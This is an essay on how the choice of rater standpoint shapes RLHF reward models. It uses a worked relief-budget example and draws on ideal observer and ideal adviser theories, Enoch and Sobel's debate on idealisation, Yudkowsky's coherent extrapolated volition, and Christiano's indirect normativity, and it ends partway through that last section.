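# Idealised human feedback and the choice of rater standpoint in value learning

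## What raters do and what makes up their standpoint

Companies train AI assistants partly on human opinion. People read pairs of the assistant's answers and mark the better one, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The standard version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is a person, or a model used in place of one, whose judgements are used in training.

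Raters' judgements depend on more than the quality of the answers. A nurse and a shop assistant may disagree about a piece of medical advice because the nurse knows more. Two people who know the same facts may still disagree about a policy because it helps one of them and harms the other. A rater's standpoint is the position from which they judge. Training makes a system produce more of what the ratings favour, so the choice of standpoint affects how the system behaves. Some researchers and philosophers have therefore looked to idealised feedback, meaning the judgements that raters would give under stated better conditions, such as having more information, more time to reflect, or no stake in the outcome.

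### From comparisons to a trained system

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. First, developers take a language model that only continues text and train it on questions paired with answers until it responds as an assistant would. Next, raters see a prompt with two responses and pick one, and developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores any response. Finally, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more probable. In this last step the reward model replaces the raters, who have not seen these prompts or responses.

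RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. Neither change helps much with questions that have no verifiable answer, where training still depends on somebody's preferences.

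The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A rater drawn at random from the pool compares two responses to the same prompt, A and B, with scores r_A and r_B. The probability that the rater picks A is P = σ(t), where t = r_A − r_B. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 0.88.

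Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and fitting minimises the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scores don't measure how good a response is in absolute terms.

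For a single pair of responses, inverting the formula gives a fitted difference r_A − r_B of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who pick A.

### A relief budget

Suppose an assistant recommends how a town should spend a relief budget. Option A saves a named child in the town who will otherwise die. Option B removes a 10% risk of death from each of 20 unnamed children abroad. Every survivor lives 40 more years. On average, B prevents two deaths (20 × 0.1) and so adds 80 years of life, against 40 for A. But B is less certain, because if the 20 risks are independent, there is a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that none of the children abroad would have died without help, in which case B saves nobody.

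In an example with invented percentages, 70% of raters in the town prefer A, so the fitted difference r_A − r_B is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Among distant raters, 70% prefer B, so the difference is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. If the pool contains equal numbers of both, half of all raters prefer A and the difference is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The reward model then scores the options equally, although each group has a majority preference. If the pool contains four townspeople for every distant rater, A gets 62% of the choices and the difference is 0.49. The recommendation can therefore change with the mix of raters recruited, even when no rater's preference changes.

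Training can then widen the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. A number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. In the idealised solution, training multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(β(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores of A and B. If a model starts at even odds and is trained on the town's ratings with β = 1, it ends up recommending A seven times out of ten, which matches the town. With β = 5, the odds are 69 to 1 in favour of A, so the system almost never recommends B, even though three in ten townspeople preferred it.

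Halpern and colleagues attribute the problem with pooling to the assumption that raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a common answer. Where raters really do disagree, fitting one score per response amounts to a vote under an unstated rule. With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, this rule ranks responses by Borda count, the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the same result for "hidden context", meaning influences on the ratings that the reward model has no access to, which usually include the rater's standpoint.

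This rule can rank an option first even when a majority prefers another option to every alternative. Add an option C to the relief case, and let 60% of raters rank the options A, C, B while 40% rank them C, B, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But all raters prefer C to B and 40% prefer C to A, an average of 70%, while A averages 60%, so the reward model ranks C first. Defending this result as a sensible compromise means defending a voting rule, which needs an argument. Many developers apply a different rule with little comment. They replace split votes with the majority's label before fitting, so a 62% preference for A enters the data as a plain win.

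### Five elements of a standpoint

The townspeople and the distant raters could differ in who they are, what they know, how they are connected to the people affected, how the case is presented to them, and what they are asked.

A rater's standpoint includes their background and experience. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and to name the parts of their identity that bore on each judgement. The relevant parts changed from one text to the next, which a form recording age and gender once would miss. This qualitative study documents how workers explain their ratings, but it cannot establish how much identity affects those ratings. A rater's temporary state may matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that people who rate under sustained strain reward different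 responses than they would after careful reflection, though the size of any effect is unknown.

Knowledge is one element of a rater's standpoint. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives the example of a model's advice on medicine dosage. A rater who does not know the safe dose can judge the answer by little except how it sounds.

A rater's standpoint also includes their relation to the people affected. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes the developers and companies behind a system from the people it affects. Its example is predictive policing, where the communities that bear most of the consequences have the least opportunity to correct the model. In the relief case, some town raters may know the child's parents, but probably none knows anyone abroad.

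How a case is presented can determine what a rater notices. Comparing two long texts is hard, and people overlook things. *DxHF* (2025), a rating interface, keeps the content of both responses but splits each into separate claims and highlights them as the rater's cursor passes, so that differences are easier to find.

A rater's answer also depends on the question asked. A participant in the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* recalls that queues filled 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the memory of it. The same visitor would answer "How is it going?" and "How was it?" differently. Similarly, a townsperson might choose A when asked which option they prefer, and B when asked which one a public adviser should recommend.

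Having more people rate doesn't reduce these influences as it would random error, because raters who share a standpoint also share its bias. The same participant also claims that in many situations ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want. The everyday examples in the dialogue make some gap plausible, but they don't measure it. It does seem clear that the usual check would miss it. Developers test a reward model on ratings held out from fitting, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that if those ratings come from the same affected population, the test cannot reveal the distortion. For instance, a reward model fitted to the town's ratings would predict the ratings of new townspeople very well, despite the distortion.

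### Three roles for raters

Whether a 70% majority should settle anything depends on the raters' role, which designers rarely specify. Coyne separates three possible roles. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They should answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees has no reason not to overrule them. Under the evidence model, a rating gives the designers a reason to believe something, either about a matter of fact or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, a rating gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are. Like a small legislature, the raters can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have such authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative selection of the population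 and the designers have consented to be bound by it.

Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own labels, or with other raters | A majority label is usually enough |
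| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Look for agreement among raters | A majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or good judges of local opinion | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Do not demand agreement or use designers' labels | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Do not demand agreement or use designers' labels | Argue from fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

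Coyne's clearest case of extension is InstructGPT, the 2022 system with which OpenAI established the three-step recipe. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they selected raters by agreement with their own labels, using a soft threshold of 75%. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as the evidence model.

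Some of these roles conflict. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with its designers destroys the independence that would give the raters authority. Extension and evidence also conflict, unless the designers simply want to follow the facts or the community's opinion. Evidence and authority are more compatible. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because of how the court selects them. Coyne is especially worried about companies that steer ratings towards their own view and then present them as the verdict of experts or the public, because the people who are still responsible for the results then appear less responsible.

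Coyne advises picking a role for each kind of question separately, according to the standard that governs it. In the relief case, how many deaths B prevents is a matter of fact and calls for people who understand risk. What the town thinks is a fact about a community. The question of which option to recommend is harder to classify. If reasonable people go on disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne would allow the roles of extension or authority but not evidence. Someone who believes there is a moral truth about relief budgets will still want evidence, and Coyne concedes that the choice is in effect metaethical, since it depends on what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. The authority role also has a gap, because a representative group has to represent some population and the result depends on which one. A sample of the town yields 0.85, while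 a sample drawn equally from both places yields 0.

Idealised feedback fits the evidence model best because, other things being equal, a better-informed rater gives better evidence. Under extension, the designers' judgements would be the ones to idealise. The authority model supports idealised feedback least. If ratings count because certain people gave them, a judgement those people never gave has less claim to count, however well informed it is.

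### Ideal preferences among the targets of alignment

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences (called "ideal preferences" in the abstract), interests, and values. If an official in the town tells the assistant to spend the relief money on saving a child, the literal instruction excludes B, which spreads the money over twenty. She may have intended more broadly for the money to do good, and just had one child in mind as she typed. An assistant that follows intentions would show her B. But intentions can rest on mistakes or be harmful in themselves.

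Revealed preferences are the preferences that a person's behaviour shows. If the official has always spent relief money locally, the assistant would infer that she prefers A. Gabriel objects that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. The official may, for example, have funded local causes because only local causes ever wrote to her. He also objects that ordinary choices are little evidence of what people prefer in emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, wish to control how others live, and learn to want less when they have had little.

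Her informed preference is what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, including facts about charities she has never heard of. Records of her behaviour don't contain it. Gabriel notes that estimating it requires applying a corrective filter to observed preferences. Someone has to choose that filter, and Gabriel points out that using one means the approach is no longer strictly empirical.

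A rating in RLHF differs somewhat from each of these because it is a stated preference between two texts, often given by somebody who will never use the answer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the standard way of reading such data, which treats people as noisily rational: they usually pick what they prefer, and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With two options, this model is the Bradley-Terry formula again. If this model were accurate, enough ratings would recover the underlying preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from it in regular ways, for instance when a change of wording changes their choice, and that people construct preferences from reasons and values rather than simply consulting preferences they already have. They would align a system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated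 by the people concerned. For the relief case, that means asking what a town's adviser owes to the town and to outsiders.

The two groups of raters may still disagree even when they are better informed. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harmful ones. A townsperson who knows every figure in the example and makes no arithmetic errors may still prefer to save the child down the road. Gabriel's last two targets, interests and values, partly address this. Interests cover what is good for the people affected, although one must still decide whose interests count, and values cover what the system morally ought to do. To exclude the townsperson's preference, a definition of idealised feedback needs some condition beyond knowledge, such as having no stake in the outcome, which philosophers include in their definition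 of the ideal observer.

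## The ideal observer and the ideal adviser

Roderick Firth gave the best-known definition of an ideal observer in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his theory, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), Kawall stresses that the approval makes the act right, and isn't just good evidence that the act was already right. Kawall names David Hume and Adam Smith as forerunners, although scholars dispute whether either held the theory.

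Ideal observer theory appeals to people who think that moral opinions can be mistaken but doubt that moral facts exist apart from anyone's reactions. Richard Brandt, whom Kawall quotes, added that the theory explains why people seek advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent, and why they drop their own opinions when these seem to reflect self-interest or ignorance.

Firth's observer has six traits. Each removes a defect that a real rater might have when judging the relief case, the choice between the named child in the town (A) and the twenty children at risk abroad (B).

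| Trait | Meaning | Defect of a real rater that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-ethical facts | Knows every fact except what is right or good | The rater doesn't know how many deaths B would prevent |
| Omnipercipient | Imagines all of these facts vividly and at once | The rater pictures the named child and hardly thinks of the other twenty |
| Disinterested | Has no stake in the outcome and no ties to particular people | The rater is the child's aunt |
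| Dispassionate | Feels no passions such as jealousy or hatred towards particular people | The rater has a grudge against the child's father |
| Consistent | Reacts in the same way whenever the same case comes up | The rater picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday |
| Otherwise normal | Has an ordinary human psychology in all other respects | The rater feels nothing when children die |

Firth leaves ethical facts out of the observer's knowledge to avoid a circular definition. If the observer already knew what was right, "right" would mean whatever someone who knows what is right approves of. The observer must also be otherwise normal, because knowledge and calm alone would not lead anyone to approve of anything. The approval has to come from ordinary human feelings such as sympathy.

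Omniscience also removes the risk from the relief case, because the observer knows which of the twenty children would die without help. For a rater, there is a 12% chance that none of them would die, a 27% chance that exactly one would, and a 61% chance that two or more would. An observer who cared only about the number of lives saved would approve of A if the true number were zero, be indifferent if it were one, and approve of B if it were higher. No rater can tell which of these is true, so even a rater with all the information that anyone could collect might still disagree with the observer.

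Disinterest removes the observer's own attachments, but it doesn't determine how the observer judges other people's attachments. Kawall, drawing on Cynthia Stark's work, notes that an impartial observer could approve of people favouring those they love. Such an observer might still approve of a town official who chose the local child.

### The ideal adviser

A related theory concerns what is good for one person. People's wishes often change as they learn more, and the change usually looks like an improvement. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who stops wanting to drink from a glass when he learns that it holds poison. Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) builds on this pattern by defining a person's good as what a fully and vividly informed version of that person, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual person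 to want or pursue. Philosophers call this informed version an ideal adviser.

The definition refers to what the adviser wants for the actual person because what the adviser wants for itself may not suit that person. For instance, an adviser who speaks every language has no use for a beginner's course in Spanish, but the actual person may need one.

A fully informed person's rating can reverse depending on whether they are choosing an answer for themselves or for their actual, less informed self. Suppose a patient asks an assistant how to take a new medicine and gets two answers, a short one that names the drug's purpose and a longer one that adds the maximum dose and the warning signs of an overdose. A fully informed version of the patient already knows all this and might prefer to read the short answer because it wastes less time, but would choose the long one for the actual patient. Telling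 raters to "answer as you would if you knew everything" doesn't make clear which of these choices they should report.

The ideal adviser keeps the person's own tastes and attachments, which Firth's disinterested observer lacks. This suits questions that mainly affect the person asking, but not the relief budget, because a townsperson's adviser could know everything about all twenty-one children and still prefer to save the one down the road. Even as an account of one person's good, the theory has to exclude some wishes, since an informed person may knowingly sacrifice their own good for others. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says that philosophers have found it hard to specify which wishes count.

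### Enoch's challenge

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argued that theories of both kinds lack a good reason to idealise the judge at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In these theories, the ideal judge's response makes something good or right.
2. People usually improve a judge or an instrument so that it will match something independent of it. They charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows.
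3. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and people would lose this reason to charge the battery.
4. A theorist who accepts the first step therefore cannot give this reason for preferring an informed judge to an uninformed one.
5. No other reason for the preference fits the aims of the theory.

If all five steps hold, idealisation is ad hoc, because the theorist has adjusted the judge until its verdicts match values the theorist already believed in.

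Most of the dispute concerns the last step. One possible reason to idealise is that it gives better answers. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would be bad for her, and only a theory that uses informed desires explains why. Enoch replies, in Sobel's summary, that one could construct many theories that give the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour.

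David Lewis pointed out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them ordinarily try to imagine it more fully, then trust the desire that results. Enoch's explanation is that people assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about what is good and that careful imagining helps them find it. He allows an exception for theorists who openly revise the ordinary concept of value. Sobel points out that many leading idealisers, including Railton, have offered their theories in that spirit, so the exception covers many of the theorists Enoch meant to criticise.

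The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out that if a person's disapproval were enough to make something wrong for that person, nobody could be mistaken and reflection would be unnecessary. This is another reason not to use people's attitudes exactly as they are, but it doesn't favour any particular way of improving them. Enoch could also describe it as another appeal to getting the right answers.

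For AI training, the strength of the challenge depends on what the ratings are for. Under Coyne's evidence model, a rating is evidence of something independent of it, so a developer has reason to improve the raters to get better evidence, just as people have reason to charge a watch so that it keeps time. This commits the developer to there being a fact, independent of the ratings, about how to spend a relief budget. A developer who denies that there is such a fact needs another reason to improve the raters.

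### Sobel's reply

Sobel answers that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what the option would actually be like. Someone who wants an option they misunderstand wants, in a sense, only the option they imagine. Accurate information makes their desire a response to the real option.

His example is a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between samples, keep the taster equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavours. They can do this double-blind, without any view about which flavour should win. The test is an idealisation with a clear purpose, but nobody needs to suppose that the taster's favourite flavour is a fact independent of what the taster likes.

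Enoch had also argued that actual desires are the natural starting point for these theories. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that would engage that person and not feel alien to them, and Enoch took this to mean the person as they are now. Sobel finds this unconvincing. People don't feel alienated from a food just because they haven't yet discovered that they like it. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse the locals' advice for fear of acquiring alien desires. Many people are also alienated from some of their actual desires.

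The reply seems to succeed for information, but the ice cream example makes the case look too easy. The taster presumably already wanted an enjoyable flavour, so tasting is only a way to find one. Sobel credits a referee with this objection and answers that Enoch can't rely on it, because Enoch thinks that a theory which favours some actual desires over others faces a similar challenge. This answers Enoch, but another critic could still raise the objection. A townsperson who wants to save as many children as possible can use information to find the option likely to do so. But if the townsperson wants this particular child to live, for the child's own sake, it is less clear why a desire that more information would produce should replace that one. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, maintains that Sobel's reply fails.

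Sobel's rationale also supports only some of Firth's traits. It gives a reason to make a judge omniscient and omnipercipient, and perhaps consistent, but not disinterested or dispassionate. The child's aunt may understand both options perfectly without being disinterested. Sobel limits his argument to a person's own well-being, so this is not a fault in it, but a developer who wants impartial raters needs a separate argument for impartiality.

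### Objections to full information

Sobel concedes that his rationale weakens to the extent that nobody could forecast the options perfectly. Fifteen years earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he had argued that nobody could, and called the approach unworkable. He now regards informed-desire theories as the most plausible available, but doesn't claim to have removed the difficulty.

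An adviser on a person's whole good has to compare entire lives. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in the separate viewpoints the person would have in all of those lives. She objects that no single perspective could contain them, because what a life is like from within depends partly on the character of the person living it. For instance, someone devout enough to know what prayer means to a monk may be unable to feel the appeal of a gambler's life. If the adviser changes enough to feel both, it is doubtful that the adviser is still a version of the original person. Firth's observer has a similar problem, since omnipercipience involves imagining every affected person's situation at once.

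Rosati also questions why people should defer to such an adviser. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of her article, reports her view that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains the worry in terms of personal ideals. The theory identifies people with their current motives, but a timid man may want to become bolder, and an adviser who shares his timidity might only tell him how to stay safe. Beaulieu answers by counting such ideals among a person's motives, so that the adviser has them too.

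Sobel's 1994 argument concerns how the adviser could learn what each life is like. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post, sets it out as a series of alternatives. An adviser who doesn't live the lives misses whatever only experience can teach, while one who lives them one after another carries memories from earlier lives into later ones. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has lived through many first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anyone would.

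If the adviser forgot each life before living the next, each first kiss would stay fresh. But the adviser would then judge from several viewpoints, and these might conflict. Restoring all the memories at the end would produce a single judge, though one who remembers each first kiss as one of thousands. Murphy (1999) quotes a more general worry from the same paper, that the limitations idealising removes help to shape how people value things. Sobel even suggests that an adviser used to far richer experiences might think its actual counterpart better off dead.

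Some replies don't require the adviser to be perfect. *Against Utilitarianism* objects that Sobel's argument depends on the adviser never making a mistake, a standard that would defeat any moral theory. The post describes Stephen Campbell's proposal, in which the adviser compares lives in pairs, uses a points system to break ties, and produces a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. It also quotes Murphy's suggestion that a theory requiring the adviser to have less information might escape the objection. But it quotes Loeb's complaint, too, that if the adviser knew only the science of the person's own day, what is good for a person would depend implausibly on the date.

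Other replies deny that the adviser needs to live the lives. According to *Against Utilitarianism*, Anton Tupa thinks factual knowledge about a life is enough to assess it, and Beaulieu thinks a single judge with a good enough memory could appreciate different viewpoints. A commenter on the forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* doubts that living a life always improves judgement of it. Someone addicted to heroin thinks taking it is a very good idea, and an adviser who had fully shared the addiction might agree. The commenter would have people use their present values to assess possible future experiences, including the experience of acquiring new desires.

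The heroin case is a strong objection to treating experience purely as information. A judge who lives a life learns what it is like, but is also changed by it. Sobel's rationale supports only the learning, and none of these replies offers a general way to separate it from the change. The commenter has a better answer to the worry about being better off dead. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser who compared ordinary life with its own would therefore see a terrible loss, while one who assessed outcomes from the actual person's position would see many possible improvements.

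These difficulties are less serious for a developer than for a philosopher who wants to define a person's good. Most raters compare two answers, and few such comparisons require knowledge of every life a person might lead. Another commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* makes the related point that a method for finding out what is good can tolerate errors that would ruin a definition. But a developer who relies on this point is treating the idealised judgement as evidence, and still has to explain what it is evidence of.

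### Disagreement among ideal observers

Firth's definition refers to what any ideal observer would approve of, so it works only if all of them react alike. The six traits don't guarantee this. Suppose B would prevent exactly two deaths. Two observers know this, imagine all the children equally vividly, and have no ties to any of them. One approves of towns that look after their own first, and the other thinks local loyalty should never outweigh a life. Since normal people differ in this way, both observers can be normal.

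In that situation neither option is right under Firth's definition, because neither has the approval of every observer. A theorist could accept this gap. A commenter on *Against Utilitarianism* does the same for the ideal adviser, proposing that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. The commenter compares this to baldness, where a good definition should leave borderline cases unsettled. The comparison helps less when an official has to decide how to spend money. Alternatively, a theorist could say that an act is right relative to one observer and wrong relative to another, but this gives up the absolutism in Firth's title.

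Adding further traits might restore agreement. Kawall describes a version in which the observer is also virtuous, and admits that this requires an independent account of the virtues. Deciding in that account whether loyalty to one's town is a virtue would go far towards settling the relief case. Enoch's challenge then becomes stronger, because the theorist needs a reason for choosing this trait beyond the verdict it produces.

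Full knowledge and vivid imagination might remove most disagreements, leaving only a few that depend on temperament. Those would still matter for training. If half of all possible ideal observers preferred A and the other half preferred B, a reward model fitted to their choices would give A and B equal scores, as it did with an even mix of town and distant raters. The developer would again have to decide which mix of judges to use.

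### Knowing what an ideal observer would say

Even if all ideal observers agreed, human raters would still have to work out what those observers would say. Kawall quotes several critics who think this is impossible. Donna Haraway dismissed appeals to such perspectives as "the god-trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Linda Zagzebski argued that people can guess an ideal observer's response only to the extent that they can approach its standpoint, at least in imagination. Anyone can try to be impartial, but it is much harder to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient, let alone to work out how one would then react.

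Kawall replies that predicting a reaction doesn't require sharing the standpoint behind it, just as someone can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. He adds that Firth's theory is a standard of what makes acts right. It doesn't require people to imitate the observer when they deliberate, so they can use whatever methods work. Marilyn Friedman recommends dialogue, because other people often notice biases that we can't see in ourselves. Margaret Urban Walker points to the insight of close friends, parents, counsellors and anthropologists. Both offered these methods as alternatives to imagining an ideal observer, but Kawall sees no reason why believers in the theory can't use them. In the relief case, this would favour letting town raters and distant raters talk to each other before they choose.

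Critics also worry that an omniscient observer might respond to facts that would never occur to a human. Kawall's example is a white lie whose wrongness depends on the weather on a planet orbiting Alpha Centauri. He thinks nobody has given a reason to take such cases seriously, and he appeals to moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement. Day knew a great deal about poverty and devoted her life to relieving it, but there is no sign that she considered the motion of distant comets. Kawall treats the approvals of such people as fallible but highly reliable evidence of what a virtuous ideal observer would approve of.

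Some relevant facts will remain unknown, such as a skilled liar's motives or the number of children abroad who would have died. Kawall handles these cases by distinguishing right acts from justified ones. Suppose the official chooses B on the best evidence available, but none of the twenty would in fact have died. An observer who counts lives would say that A was the right choice, but could still approve of her decision as justified given what she knew. Raters can likewise judge which option the evidence justifies recommending, even when they can't say which is right because that depends on unknown deaths.

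Kawall's defence is persuasive for easy cases. Most people can tell that an informed and impartial observer would disapprove of torture, and can explain why. The defence is weaker where informed and decent people disagree, as they may about local loyalty. Kawall argues that a person can know the observer's verdict by being reliable about it, without being certain or knowing that they know. That may be enough for an individual with good judgement, but a developer hiring raters needs a way to tell which candidates are reliable, and has no recorded verdicts of an ideal observer to compare them with. Choosing exemplars raises the same difficulty, because people in the town and people abroad may each admire someone who shares their view of what the town owes to strangers.

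## Extrapolated and reflectively endorsed judgement as a training target

A developer can start from real raters and ask how their judgements would change if they thought longer, learned more or became better people. This avoids having to describe an ideal observer, but the developer still has to say which changes count as improvements. The result may also depend heavily on which raters the process starts with.

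### Three judgements from one rater

Suppose Ruth, who lives in the town from the relief case, compares an assistant's three possible answers to the official. One recommends saving the named child, one recommends protecting the twenty children abroad, and one sets out both options and leaves the decision to the official. Ruth immediately picks the first. When a researcher asks her to think it over, she realises that she favours the child because he lives nearby. She decides that neighbours should look after each other, and stands by her choice. This is reflective endorsement, which means she approves of her judgement after considering it and where it came from.

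Suppose also that Ruth would choose the answer recommending B if she spent a month studying both programmes, meeting families in both places and arguing with people who disagreed with her. That choice is her extrapolated judgement under this process. She might choose differently after a month alone with mortality tables, so her extrapolated judgement isn't defined until someone specifies the process. Which process is the right one is a further question.

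Finally, Ruth dislikes her habit of telling people what to do. The person she wishes to be would choose the answer that leaves the decision to the official. The month of study wouldn't lead her to this answer, because learning about children's health wouldn't change that habit.

A reward model would learn something different from each of these judgements, and some are harder for a developer to collect than others. Ruth can report her endorsement in a few minutes. Her judgement after a month of study takes a month to collect, unless someone can predict it. A developer can collect the judgement of the person she wishes to be only if she becomes that person.

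### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) combined all of these changes in one proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He intended it as the goal of a future AI that would be far more capable than any person and could predict how human minds would develop. The proposal describes in detail what extrapolating a judgement might involve, though it was never a method for training assistants on ratings.

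Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humanity as a whole would want under eight conditions.

"Knew more" corrects mistakes like Fred's, while "thought faster" adds time and reasoning ability. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

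"Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

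The phrase "had grown up farther together" adds other people to the extrapolation. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become "in a padded cell", because people improve partly by living and arguing with each other. He allows that our volition might exclude some social influences, such as trash television.

Two conditions concern agreement. Under the proposal, the AI acts "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", so it should leave the options open if humanity's future depends on a choice people haven't made yet. It also acts where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which covers conflicts between people. The last two conditions apply to the method itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people's own wishes determine which of their desires the method includes. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the method rewrite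 or replace itself if people would want that.

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become less reliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone might or might not want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education before agreeing, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

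When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the method considers how strong and clear each preference is as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing something about. In Yudkowsky's example, a person's distant future self has an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That is a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess. While writing, Yudkowsky began to worry that people could never get rid of a bad starting rule if every change required compromise, and he came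 to treat the rules about degrees of influence as optional.

In the relief case, suppose the town's extrapolated wishes strongly favour A, while those of the families abroad strongly favour B. Neither option has coherent support, so the AI would act on neither. It might still stop someone from stealing the money, since almost everyone would object to that. Leaving the decision to people is reasonable for a machine that could otherwise remake the world, but it helps much less with an assistant that has to give the official some answer, because a delay could also lead to deaths.

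CEV also assumes that the people it starts with mostly wish to be better in ways that others could welcome. Fred happens to wish he hated less. If he wished he were more ruthless, CEV would extrapolate him towards ruthlessness under the same clause, and only other people's opposition would keep that wish from having any effect. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation "seeks out the light in human nature" but immediately adds that he isn't sure.

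Yudkowsky is also much more cautious about people extrapolating each other's volition. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks a friend should accept this, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. A company that overrules its raters on the grounds that they would agree after enough reflection is in much the same position as the politician.

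### A simulated person who deliberates

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define this kind of idea exactly. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would find the right goal, without stating the goal itself. Christiano thought his version was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

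The definition has four steps:

1. Data from a brain scan pick out a mathematical model of one person.
2. The definition places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and plenty of time, perhaps centuries.
3. The person works out what the AI should do, with whatever help they can create.
4. The process produces an output, and this output defines the AI's utility, the quantity that the AI tries to make as large as possible.

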